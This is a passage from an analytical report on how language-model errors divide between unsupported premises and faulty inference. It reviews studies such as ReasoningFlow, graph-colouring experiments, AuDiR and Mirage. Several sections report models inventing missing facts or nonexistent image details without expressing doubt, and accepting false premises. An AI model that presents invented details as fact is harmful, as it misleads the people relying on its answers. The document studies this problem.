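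*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how often mistakes in written reasoning contribute to the final answer. The team collected 1,260 solutions from five models, covering competition mathematics, science questions and debate topics. Gemini models divided the solutions into about 248,000 steps and marked which earlier steps each one drew on, so the team could trace an answer back to its sources. The team had first worked out the labeling scheme by hand on 31 solutions. For mathematics and science, a Gemini model also judged whether each reasoning step was correct.

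The team sorted the incorrect steps by whether they contributed to a correct final answer, a wrong one, or none. The table shows the combined counts for mathematics and science.

| Models | Incorrect steps | Not used | Led to a correct answer | Led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 8,134 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Two other models | 1,126 | 44.0% | 13.5% | 42.5% |

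For the reasoning models, the paper itself reports 79.6%, 6.0% and 14.4%. Those figures match an average that weights each combination of model and test equally, even though one combination has 61 incorrect steps and another has 3,398. Either way, the reasoning models left most of their incorrect steps unused. The two other models, which do not produce long reasoning before they answer, used more than half of theirs.

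Lee and colleagues checked 30 of the unused errors by hand. In 12 cases the model had switched to another approach, and in 10 it had corrected the error. Only 3 were labelling mistakes, in which the step did contribute to the answer. The judgements of correctness were less reliable. Of 153 steps that the Gemini model had marked as incorrect, the team considered 94 clearly wrong, 29 partly wrong and 30 not wrong.

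They also had GPT-5.1 relabel one reasoning model's mathematics solutions. The share of errors that went unused hardly changed, at 89.7% compared with 89.3%, but the share that led to wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused therefore looks solid, but the split among the rest is uncertain.

These figures cover all kinds of mistakes, not just unsupported premises, and they count steps rather than answers. A solution with ten unsupported premises counts towards H even if its answer relies on only one of them. So the results suggest that counting every unsupported statement would greatly exaggerate H, but they don't show that H is rare in reasoning models.

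### Written steps and actual dependence

Lee and colleagues call a step unused if the text does not build on it, but the step might still have influenced the model. To examine this influence, they used an existing method that hides one step from the model and measures how much this changes the model's predictions for the words of a later step. A large change suggests that the later step depends on the hidden one.

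They tried this on two models and compared the results with the connections in the text. The measured effects were not much better at predicting those connections than choosing the nearest earlier steps. They then looked at 30 pairs of steps with some of the strongest measured effects but no direct connection in the labels. Labelling mistakes explained only 23% of these pairs. In the rest, the text showed no connection or only a distant one.

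This is evidence against reading a model's dependence set directly from its written steps, and it fits the earlier finding that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. But other research suggests that the measurement becomes noisy when two steps are far apart. It also tracks the effect on the wording of a later step, while Definition 1 concerns the effect on the answer. The mismatch alone therefore does not show whether the written steps or the measurement is more accurate.

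When the reasoning models commented favourably on one of their own earlier steps, that step was correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% when they expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when they were negative. Expressed doubt is therefore a useful sign that a step may be wrong, but it does not show whether the answer relies on that step.

A more direct test, based on Definition 1, is to change a premise and see whether the answer changes. In version B, a researcher could replace "60 mph" with "40 mph" in the model's written steps and let the model continue. If it then answered 4.5 hours, its answer would depend on the written speed. If it still answered 3 hours, the written speed probably didn't determine its answer.

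## Does the split show what caused the error?

The split does not show what caused an error. It sorts wrong answers by whether they relied on an unsupported premise, but an answer can rely on one and be wrong for another reason. Every other wrong answer counts as an inference error, even if better reasoning could not have prevented it. Finding the cause requires changing the premise or the inference and checking whether the answer becomes right.

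### Four combinations

Either all of an answer's premises are supported or at least one isn't, and its inference may be good or bad. The table gives an example of each combination from the train problem, where the true speed is 40 mph and the right answer is 4.5 hours.

| | Good inference | Bad inference |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises supported** | The question gives 40 mph. 180 ÷ 40 = 4.5 hours, right | The question gives 40 mph. 180 × 40 = 7,200 hours, wrong |
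| **An unsupported premise** | The model assumes 60 mph. 180 ÷ 60 = 3 hours, wrong | The model assumes 60 mph. 180 × 60 = 10,800 hours, wrong |

The split depends only on the row, so the answer of 10,800 hours counts entirely as assumption error even though the model also multiplied when it should have divided.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, used a similar table for single steps of reasoning. They altered well-known logic puzzles so that the familiar answers were no longer correct, then used GPT-4o to sort the steps written by five small open models. About half the steps were sound. Another 25–35% reached a wrong conclusion, from either a correct or an incorrect premise, and fewer than 6% reached a correct conclusion from a flawed premise. The rest were only restatements. These shares are rough because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time.

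Their table compares premises with conclusions, while the table above compares premises with inferences. They call "The train travels at 60 mph, so the trip takes 3 hours" a compounded failure because its premise and conclusion are both wrong, even though the division is correct. They need a further label, "consequential error", for conclusions that are wrong only because of the premise.

### Miscalculations in the assumption error

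Suppose the question leaves out the speed, and the model happens to guess 40 mph but then multiplies instead of dividing. It answers 7,200 hours, as it would have if the question had given the speed. The guess didn't cause the error, but the loss still counts as assumption error.

In the example with 1,000 questions, 180 wrong answers relied on an unsupported premise. If the model guessed the true value in 30 of them and then miscalculated, those 30 still contribute 0.03 to the assumption error of 0.18. Nobody could tell from the two terms alone that miscalculation caused these 30 errors.

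### The inference error is a remainder

The other 70 wrong answers in that example did not count towards H. They might break down as follows.

| Reason for the loss | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad inference | The model multiplies 180 by 40 | 35 |
| Missing information | The question omits the speed and the model asks for it, but the grader accepts only 4.5 hours | 15 |
| Unlisted assumption | The model assumes 60 mph, but the speed is not on its list of premises | 10 |
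| Ambiguous question | The trip is "180 miles, there and back", and the model and the grader disagree about whether 180 miles covers both directions | 6 |
| Wrong answer key | The model correctly answers 4.5 hours, but the key says 5.4 | 4 |

The inference error is 0.07, but bad inference accounts for only half of it. (An annotator could also redescribe some of these cases, for example by treating the model's reading of "there and back" as a premise.)

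Test designers do run into these problems. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a puzzle whenever a model found a logically valid answer that they had not intended. Wei, Ma and Chen (2026) describe an error in an early answer key for *AuDiR*, a test of reasoning about sounds. One set of questions asks which of two vessels is taller, judging by the pitch each makes as it fills with water. The researchers first worked out the answers from the pitch too, but it was not precise enough for two vessels whose heights differed by one centimetre, and the key had them the wrong way round. They now take the answer from ruler measurements. Under the old key, a model that reasoned perfectly would have received a loss of 1, and the split would have counted it as inference error.

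Missing information can also produce inference error when the audit works perfectly. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that, with a perfect audit, their method never relies on an unsupported premise, so all the remaining risk is inference error. They note that the answer may still be wrong, depending on the probability the method assigns to each possible value of a missing premise. Suppose 60% of the trains that people ask about travel at 60 mph and 40% at 40 mph, and the question never gives the speed. If the model has to name a time, its best answer is 3 hours, the time at 60 mph. That answer is wrong 40% of the time, and better reasoning could not lower that rate.

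### A test for causes

We can find what caused a wrong answer by asking what would have made it right. One test is whether the model would have answered correctly if the question had supplied the true value of the premise. The other is whether it would have answered correctly if it had reasoned correctly from the premises it used. The table applies both tests to four wrong answers.

| Wrong answer | Counted as | Right with the true speed? | Right with the correct calculation? |
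|---|---|---|---|
| Given 40 mph, multiplies: 7,200 hours | Inference error | No, it already had the true speed | Yes |
| Assumes 60 mph, divides: 3 hours | Assumption error | Yes | No, it already divided correctly |
| Guesses 40 mph, multiplies: 7,200 hours | Assumption error | No, still 7,200 hours | Yes |
| Assumes 60 mph, multiplies: 10,800 hours | Assumption error | No, 7,200 hours | No, 3 hours |

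For the lucky guess, the tests point to the calculation, while the split points to the assumption. In the last row, neither repair alone is enough.

These tests are harder to carry out than they look in the table. Because a model's answers vary, a researcher has to run both the original and the repaired question many times and compare how often the model answers each correctly. Supplying a speed also changes the question's wording, which could affect the model's calculation.

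### Errors with two causes

The answer of 10,800 hours has a loss of 1 and two faults, the speed and the calculation. How much of the loss we attribute to each fault depends on which we correct first. If we correct the speed first, the answer stays wrong until we also correct the calculation, so the calculation seems responsible for the whole loss. If we correct the calculation first, the speed seems responsible for the whole loss. We could average the two orders and assign 0.5 to each fault, but nothing about the model makes this the correct way to divide the loss.

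In other cases, repairing either fault is enough to correct the answer. Suppose the question is whether the trip takes more than 2 hours, and the right answer is yes. The model assumes 60 mph and makes a slip that halves its result, so it gets 1.5 hours and answers no. With the true speed and the same slip, it would get 2.25 hours and answer yes. With the assumed speed and no slip, it would get 3 hours and also answer yes. Each fault therefore passes the test for a cause. Counting each as responsible for the full loss would give a total of 2 for one wrong answer, whereas the same method gives 0 for the answer of 10,800 hours.

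Researchers who trace failures in multi-step AI systems use various conventions to deal with this. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements for it turns failure into success when all the later steps are rerun. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction can fix the answer, and treats later faults as its consequences. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a model to judge which repairs would work, and assigns responsibility by preset rules if several would. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues similarly gave GPT-4o an order of preference among categories for mistakes that fit more than one.

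How much of the solution we rerun also matters. If we correct the speed and let the model redo everything after it, the model might divide correctly the second time, and we would wrongly attribute the corrected calculation to the change in speed. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) compared two kinds of repair on 51 failures of systems that search for evidence in several stages, with a fault planted in the second stage. Repairing a stage while holding the others fixed identified the planted fault in 59% of cases, compared with 14% when the system regenerated everything after the repair.

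*CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service systems, assigns causes more cautiously. Where feasible, it replays a failure while varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately, and it labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown" when it cannot isolate the cause. The split has no such label because it always counts an answer with both faults as an assumption error.

### Models that invented edges

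In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) came close to testing for causes in a task where unsupported premises are easy to recognise. They gave models graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. The model had to colour the vertices so that no edge joined two vertices of the same colour, or say that this was impossible.

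The prompts listed every edge and came in two versions. The "Math" version described a graph with numbered vertices. In the "Friends" version, the vertices were people going to a party, and nobody wanted to wear the same colour shirt as a friend.

The main set had 500 graphs with eight vertices and four colours, and each model tried each graph five times in each version. In most of the errors, the model answered "impossible" although a colouring existed. Heyman and Zylberberg read the models' reasoning and found that it often mentioned edges that were not in the prompt.

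For example, suppose friends must wear different colours, and five people are all friends with one another except George and Heather. Four colours are enough, because George and Heather can wear the same one. If the model adds the false premise that they are friends, its conclusion that four colours are not enough follows correctly from that premise, but the answer is wrong.

An invented edge can only add a restriction, so any colouring that satisfies both the real and invented edges also satisfies the real ones. Invented edges can therefore explain a wrong "impossible" answer but not an invalid colouring. If the real graph is impossible to colour, a model that invents an edge and answers "impossible" is still right.

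Heyman and Zylberberg checked whether each wrong answer of "impossible" would have been right if the invented edges had existed. The table shows two of the highest proportions of wrong answers that would have been right, and the lowest.

| Model | Version | Wrong "impossible" answers | Right if the invented edges existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Math | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Friends | 16 | 15 (94%) |
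| Grok 3 Mini Beta, low effort | Math | 143 | 17 (12%) |

This check separates two kinds of answer that the split groups together. If the graph would be impossible to colour with the invented edge, the model's conclusion follows from its premises, as with "60 mph, so 3 hours". If the graph could still be coloured, the model must also have made another mistake.

For DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, invented edges can account for nearly all of these errors. For Grok at low effort, most of the errors seem to have another cause, though the search for invented edges probably missed some. Heyman and Zylberberg scanned the text with programs and reviewed the apparent false claims by hand, so they treat their counts as approximate lower limits. They could not see Gemini's full reasoning, so they relied on the explanation given with its answer.

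They call a match "evidence (though not proof)" that the invented edge caused the error. The model might have reached "impossible" in some other way and mentioned the edge only when explaining its answer. Some matches could also be coincidences, because adding one edge to a graph that already has many is often enough to make colouring impossible.

### Problems designed to provoke the error

Their next experiment did not depend on the models' written reasoning. They had noticed that models most often invented edges between the highest-numbered vertices, especially 6 and 7. In the Friends version, the models usually invented a friendship between George and Heather, the last two names on the list.

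They created two new sets of 400 graphs. Every graph could be coloured and had 20 to 23 of the 28 possible edges. In the first set, each graph had at least one missing edge that would make colouring impossible if added. In the second set, the edge between vertices 6 and 7 was always missing, and adding it would always make colouring impossible.

If invented edges cause errors, models should make more errors on the first set than on the colourable graphs in the original set, many of which had fewer edges. They should make even more on the second set, because it targets the edge that models invent most often. Error rates rose in this order for almost all the models in both versions. For Grok at low effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of wrong "impossible" answers that invented edges could explain also rose sharply. So even for a single model, the main cause of error depends on the questions.

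This is stronger evidence than the matches in the text, because it predicts which graphs will produce wrong final answers. However, the second set may be harder for another reason. If adding an edge between 6 and 7 makes a graph impossible to colour, every valid colouring of the original graph must give both vertices the same colour. The second set may therefore have fewer valid colourings, which could make one harder to find even for a model that never invents edges. A closer comparison would use graphs that become impossible to colour when a different edge is added, one that models rarely invent.

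Another of their results counts against this alternative explanation. Their earlier paper, *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025), reported more errors on graphs that were harder to colour without revising earlier choices. They concluded that reasoning models were weak at exploring possibilities, which would be an inference problem. But the models also tended to make more errors on graphs with more edges. When they compared graphs with the same number of edges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on the supposedly harder ones. They withdrew their earlier explanation but could not explain the reversal.

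They also tested two of the strongest models, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini Beta at high effort, on graphs with 12 vertices and six colours. Both models had higher error rates than on the smaller graphs, but still no more than a few percent. Invented edges could account for most of the wrong "impossible" answers, except for Grok's in the Math version, where they could account for 9 of 24.

All the models date from September 2024 to spring 2025, and there seems to be no published replication on newer ones. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same problem in the older GPT-4, which often claimed, when checking a finished colouring, that two vertices of the same colour were joined when they were not. Current models may invent edges much less often, but even if the percentages are out of date, the results still show how to test whether an unsupported premise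 caused an error.

### Supplying the rule and the observations

AuDiR tests for causes more directly, by giving the model part of the solution. Each of its 201 multiple-choice questions comes with a sound clip. In one, the model must work out how fast a car was going as it passed a microphone. It needs the pitch of the engine as the car approaches and as it moves away, and the rule that relates the change in pitch to speed.

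Wei and colleagues first gave the model only the clip and the question. They then added the rule, and finally wrote out the observations as well (here, the two pitches). As a control, they gave it the question and the rule without the clip. The table gives the results for Gemini-3.8-flash, the only model with complete results so far.

| What the model received | Correct | Questions first answered correctly at this stage |
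|---|---|---|
| Clip and question | 29.3% | 59 |
| Clip, question and rule | 31.3% | 20 |
| Clip, question, rule and observations | 98.5% | 122 |
| Question and rule, no clip | 23.9% | not applicable |

Under the convention for word problems, the observations are premises and the rule is part of the inference. The results therefore suggest that the model could reason well from the right premises but could rarely get them from the sound. They do not show whether it invented false pitches, guessed an answer, or recognised something in the clip without working out the pitches.

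Wei and colleagues label each question by the first stage at which the model gets it right. They call the 20 questions "missing knowledge" and the 122 "failed perception". A question would count as "failed application" if the model got it wrong at all three stages, which never happened. They warn that the labels describe how the model responds to help and do not identify a unique internal cause.

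Guessing makes the smaller groups particularly hard to interpret. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. The model did little better than this before it received the observations. A model that guessed independently at the first two stages and always succeeded at the third would produce groups of about 50, 38 and 113 on average. The observed groups were 59, 20 and 122. The 20 questions under "missing knowledge" are therefore weak evidence that the model lacked a rule.

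More help also sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The model got 16 questions right without the rule but wrong with it, and another 2 right with the rule but wrong once it also had the observations. All 18 keep the label from the first time the model got them right.

The order of the stages matters too, as it did for the train. Wei and colleagues never supplied the observations without the rule. Some of the 122 questions may have needed both, and others only the observations. To investigate, they asked the model to state the rule for each of the 18 types of question. It gave the expected rule for 10 types, and supplying the rule for these didn't raise accuracy overall. For 5 types it gave an incomplete rule, and supplying the full one raised accuracy from 20.7% to 32.8%. This fits the idea that the rule helps when the model doesn't already know it, but the model graded its own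 statements of the rules.

The large gain from the observations is much harder to attribute to chance. However, Wei and colleagues ran each question only once at each stage, and they have not yet tested whether people can hear the relevant sounds. Some of their checks also gave results that conflicted with the written observations. The model may find a written pitch easier to use than one it hears, so the gain does not show how much the model would improve if it heard better.

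### Right answers about missing images

An unsupported premise can accompany a correct answer, as with the lucky guess of 40 mph. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. Averaged across question categories, every model described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas.

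They then gave four models the questions from six standard tests of image and video understanding, again without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. Asadi and colleagues point out that such an answer can be correct and come with coherent reasoning, even though the reasoning describes an image that does not exist.

One of the tests, MicroVQA, has 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 got 43.8% of them right without the images and 61.5% with them. Suppose that every answer without an image relied on an invented one. P(H) would be 1, and the split would count the whole error rate of 56.2% as assumption error. But with the real images, the model still got 38.5% wrong. Supplying the missing evidence therefore reduced the error by about 18 percentage points, less than a third of what the split would attribute to assumptions. (Even with the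 image, the model may have misread it, so some of the remaining errors could also involve unsupported premises.)

The answers may not have relied on the invented images. The question may have contained enough clues to answer it, and the model may have added the description without using it, in which case H would not occur. Asadi and colleagues found that such clues can be very informative. They trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it outscored both the leading models and radiologists on new questions from the same test.

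They also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to make its best guess. On all three tests where they tried this, its accuracy was lower than when it wasn't told. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it has an image can use patterns in the question that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. The instruction might also have changed the model's approach in other ways.

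## How large is each part in practice?

Nobody seems to have measured the two terms directly for a broad range of questions. Several studies have sorted models' mistakes into similar categories, and they usually found more mistakes in inference than in premises. The proportions depend heavily on the task, especially on whether the question supplies the facts the model needs.

### What an estimate requires

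A direct estimate needs a sample of answers, each with a loss and a label for H. In the example with 1,000 questions, the estimates were 0.18 for the assumption error and 0.07 for the inference error.

Another sample would give slightly different figures. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.156 to 0.204 for the assumption error and from 0.054 to 0.086 for the inference error. With 100 questions and the same proportions, the intervals would be about 0.105 to 0.255 and 0.02 to 0.12, so they would overlap.

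If right answers have a loss of 0, a labeller can estimate both terms by labelling only the 250 wrong answers. Estimating P(H) and E[L | H] also requires checking the 750 right answers, because 120 of them relied on an unsupported premise. Most of the studies below classified only wrong answers, so they can't show how often a model relies on unsupported premises. At best, they show how its error divides between the two terms.

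### Studies that sort wrong answers

Zeng and colleagues divide hallucinations into "data-driven" ones, which come from wrong or incomplete knowledge, and "reasoning-driven" ones, which come from faults such as logical missteps. On an instruction-following test, they attribute 88.9% of 3,499 errors to reasoning and 11.1% to factual inaccuracies. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, they attribute about 98% of 1,985 wrong answers to reasoning.

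Zeng and colleagues report 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual errors on MATH-500, which add up to 1,965 rather than their total of 1,985. The 19 may be a misprint for 39, which would match the total and make the factual share 2.0%, close to the 1.9% they report. Either way, few of the errors on this test are factual.

An unsupported premise can still be factually correct. If a model guesses 40 mph, happens to be right, and then miscalculates, a labeller looking for factual errors would find none in the guess and would blame the reasoning instead of the assumption.

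Li, Song and colleagues (2025) found the two parts much closer in size in *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*. They combined facts from Wikipedia into yes-or-no questions and had nine models, the newest of which were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answer and list the knowledge they used. On average, about half of the hallucinated answers contained wrong inference and 42.0% contained wrong knowledge. Between 7.9% and 21.1% contained both, depending on the model.

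One example is a clear inference error. A model had to say whether the cartoon *Ben 10* aired in the first three years after 2000. It correctly recalled that the series ran from 2005 to 2008, but concluded that this fell between 2001 and 2003.

Under the split, answers with both faults count toward the assumption error. If the 42.0% excludes them, adding them would raise the assumption share to at least half. The questions also supply almost none of the facts needed to answer them. Under a strict convention, everything the model recalls is therefore unsupported, so H occurs in every answer. The comparison makes sense only if correctly recalled facts count as supported.

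The labels are fairly rough. A program extracted the entities (people, places and so on) and the relations between them from each model's stated reasons, then compared both with the correct facts. It labelled an answer as wrong knowledge if the entities matched poorly and as wrong inference if the relations did. The false claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize names the right entities and gets only the relation wrong, so the program would apparently label it as wrong inference. The study may therefore understate wrong knowledge.

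Li and colleagues chose the cut-off for a poor match by examining 270 answers, and this cut-off classified all of them correctly. From this they estimate that the program is 99.6% accurate at detecting whether an answer contains a hallucination. The estimate does not measure how well the program tells the two kinds apart.

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict the output of 427 short Python programs on various inputs. The models were right 85–98% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of input. Three of the researchers independently labelled the failures by hand, and three others reviewed the labels and settled disagreements by discussion.

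Excluding deliberately invalid inputs, the counts for the nine categories add up to 1,400 failures. Nearly half, 670, were computation errors, such as adding 2, 3, 1 and 2 and getting 9. Another 97 came from misreading the input, which is an assumption error under the split.

Two categories are harder to classify. In 55 failures, the model was wrong about what one of Python's built-in functions does, which could be a false premise about Python or a misapplied rule. In another 34, which the researchers call hallucinations, the model made errors such as inventing a large number instead of calculating it. The program and its input determine that number, so a labeller could treat this as a bad inference or as an invented premise. The assumption share is 7% if we count only the misread inputs and 13% if we add both these categories.

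These categories describe what went wrong in the written reasoning, but correcting that fault does not always correct the final answer. For 439 of the computation errors, Abdollahi and colleagues gave the model the correct result of the step it had miscalculated and let it continue. The model still got the final answer wrong in 181 cases. Some of these contained other faults, such as a mishandled loop, and in others the model failed to use the correct result or made a new mistake.

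### A different two-part formula

Zeng and colleagues also derive a formula for the size of a model's error. It uses the same names, "data-driven" and "reasoning-driven", but it divides errors differently from their counts. They represent each answer as a point in space, so that the distance between two points measures how much the answers differ in meaning. They then use the triangle inequality, which states that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly:

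‖u\* − u‖ ≤ ‖u\* − E[u]‖ + ‖u − E[u]‖

Here u\* is the correct answer, u is the model's answer, and E[u] is the average of the answers the model might give to the same question. The first term on the right, the data-driven term, measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. The second, the reasoning-driven term, measures how far this particular answer is from the model's average.

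Suppose a model uses the train's correct speed of 40 mph but always multiplies when it should divide, so it answers 7,200 hours every time. Its average answer is also 7,200 hours, so the reasoning-driven term is zero. The whole error is counted in the data-driven term, even though the model's only mistake is in its reasoning.

Conversely, the reasoning-driven term can include error from a model that reasons correctly but whose guesses vary. Suppose the question leaves out the speed, and the model assumes 60 mph half the time and 40 mph the other half, always dividing correctly. It answers 3 hours or 4.5 hours, for an average of 3.75. If the correct answer is 4.5 hours, an answer of 3 is off by 1.5 hours, with 0.75 assigned to the data-driven term and 0.75 to the reasoning-driven term.

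The formula therefore separates consistent errors from variable ones. This is useful for some purposes, since averaging several answers can reduce variable errors but not consistent ones. But either kind of error can come from a bad assumption or a bad inference.

Zeng and colleagues tested simplified scores for the two terms on different kinds of task. The score for the data-driven term had a correlation of 0.84 on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, and 0.42 on MATH-500. The score for the reasoning-driven term had a correlation of 0.39 on SQuAD and 0.88 on MATH-500. This is some evidence that the scores respond to different kinds of difficulty, but it does not show that they separate premises from inferences.

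### Why the shares vary with the task

The table collects the shares from the studies of wrong answers.

| Study | Task | Nearest to assumption error | Nearest to inference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Following instructions | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 1–2% | About 98% |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | Predicting a program's output | 7–13% | 87–93% |
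| Li and colleagues | Combining facts from Wikipedia | 42.0%, perhaps excluding answers with both faults | About half |

Mathematics problems and programs usually contain everything the model needs, and they require many steps, any of which could go wrong, so most errors are inference errors. The Wikipedia questions require the model to recall facts first, so assumption errors are more common.

The assumption error may be large even when the prompt supplies all the facts. The graph-colouring prompts listed every edge, but invented edges could still explain most of some models' wrong answers. The percentages also differ between models, so none of them applies to language models in general.

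The mix of questions can change the shares even if the model stays the same. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 9,448 questions in four groups, each designed to produce one kind of failure. The groups cover facts that models often get wrong, facts that a model may never have learned, reasoning, and following instructions. The paper calculates a "hallucination rate" for each group, which is 100% minus the model's score. The table shows GPT-5.2 and the three models with the lowest average rates.

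| Model | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.80% | 6.35% | 19.68% | 15.77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.31% | 12.80% | 17.19% | 10.85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.48% | 8.12% | 21.59% | 16.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.83% | 5.57% | 24.67% | 15.35% |

These are error rates within each group, not shares of a model's mistakes. If GPT-5.2 answered 100 questions from the first group and 100 on reasoning at these rates, reasoning errors would make up 58% of its mistakes. With 300 questions from the first group instead of 100, they would make up 32%.

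The groups also don't match the two terms exactly. Of the 2,995 reasoning questions, 642 ask for a summary, and a common fault in summaries is adding something the source doesn't support. The split would count this as an assumption error. Some instructions concern format, such as writing without commas. The split would count the loss from breaking such a rule as inference error, even though the model may have made neither a bad assumption nor a bad inference.

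Wu and colleagues also compared how the models ranked on each group. The rankings for wrong knowledge and for wrong reasoning had a correlation of 0.68, so models that make fewer mistakes of one kind tend to make fewer of the other. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from general ability.

### Tests with missing premises

Some tests remove a fact from each question to see whether the model invents it. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) removes necessary premises from school word problems in GSM8K, a standard set. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses language puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from several examples. Deleting one example makes the puzzle unsolvable. Comparing a model's answers to the original and altered puzzles helps to show whether it detects the gap or simply has trouble with that kind of puzzle.

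Flawed questions can also come from ordinary mistakes. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, includes questions that its organisers had rejected because they were inconsistent or lacked an assumption. A model gets credit only if it explains that the question has no well-defined answer as written. Specific answers and refusals that don't engage with the mathematics count as wrong.

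In tests like these, almost any definite answer depends on an invented premise. We can therefore use the share of definite answers as a rough estimate of P(H) on the test, without examining the reasoning.

The estimate is less reliable for multiple-choice questions. In one experiment with their incomplete finance questions, Dai and colleagues replaced the original answer with "None of the above", but models often still chose a specific option. Dai and colleagues interpret this as the models assuming a default value for the missing fact, but a model could also choose an option because it looks familiar, without assuming any value.

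A model can detect that information is missing and still fill it in, so Gu and colleagues used one language-model judge to check whether a response had detected the omission and another to check whether it had declined to answer. They counted asking for clarification as declining.

Performance also depends on what is missing. Tong and colleagues tested six kinds of missing or conflicting information, and none of the models they list did well on all six. A single score for "handling missing premises" therefore depends on how many problems of each kind the test contains.

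These tests measure a tendency to invent missing facts. They do not measure P(H) in ordinary use, because the people who design them decide how often a fact is missing. The law of total probability shows the difference:

P(H) = P(missing) × P(H | missing) + P(complete) × P(H | complete)

Suppose a model invents the missing fact in 60% of incomplete questions and relies on an unsupported premise in 2% of complete ones. On a test with only incomplete questions, P(H) is 0.60. If half the questions are incomplete, it is 0.31. If only 5% of users' questions are incomplete,

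P(H) = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.030 + 0.019 = 0.049

The 60% comes from a test with missing premises, but the other figures need other sources. Such a test leaves out complete questions, which account for nearly two fifths of the cases of H here. Users' incomplete questions may also be easier or harder to recognise than ones a researcher has edited.

These tests also tend to exaggerate E[L | H]. If the grader marks every definite answer as wrong, every answer with H has a loss of 1. In ordinary use, many invented premises are harmless or happen to be true, and the answer is still right.

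### Tests with false premises

Other tests add a false statement and check whether the model corrects it. For example, a user might ask, "Since this train travels at 60 mph, how long will it take to go 180 miles?" when the train actually travels at 40 mph. A model that answers 3 hours has accepted the user's false premise rather than invented its own.

Whether this counts as H depends on what evidence the model is supposed to use. If the question itself is evidence, it supports 60 mph, and the wrong answer counts as inference error, as with the misprinted question. If the model is supposed to rely on a timetable that gives 40 mph, then 60 mph is unsupported, and the same answer counts as assumption error. Madiraju took the second approach, treating only the original problem as evidence. The same answers on a false-premise test can therefore count toward either term.

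### Results for recent models

*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card, or test report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On questions selected to contain false premises, that model rejected the premise in 80.0% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 76.0%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 56.7%. Even the best of the three therefore failed to reject a false premise in one case out of five.

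Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has separate tests for factual hallucinations, false premises and missing context. This is useful because a model can improve on one and get worse on another. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model was less likely than earlier ones to hallucinate inputs it had not received. But when it had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

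Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated factual claims slightly more. The model also stated a surprising number of answers confidently when it was unsure.

Accuracy and wrong answers can rise together because a model can also decline to answer. Suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 30. A newer one gets 58 right and 25 wrong, and declines 17. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.5, the total risk falls from 0.35 to 0.335. If declining has a loss of 0.1 instead, the risk rises from 0.23 to 0.267. So a higher hallucination rate does not necessarily mean a higher total risk.

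### How well labellers agree

The size of each term also depends on which people or programs label the answers. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 312 papers and company reports and proposes a scheme that records unsupported premises and invalid inferences separately. Unlike the split, this scheme can record both faults in one answer, such as the 10,800 hours in the train example.

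The scheme has three more labels: whether later steps reuse an error, whether the final answer contradicts the written reasoning, and whether the model broke a rule about when to answer. Each label can be yes, no or unknown. "Unknown" is important for models that hide their reasoning, because a labeller who can't see the steps can't rule out an unsupported premise.

In one example, a model calculates the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, then uses the wrong number in later steps. This is an invalid inference with reuse. In another, the model's earlier steps lead to the right option, but it selects a different one. Both are inference errors under the split, but correcting a calculation would not help with the second.

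The unsupported-premise label differs from H because the model might not use the premise. The reuse label helps show whether it does, but it covers only connections in the written reasoning.

Two members of Yu's laboratory tested the scheme by independently labelling 48 cases with a total of 334 steps. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

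κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

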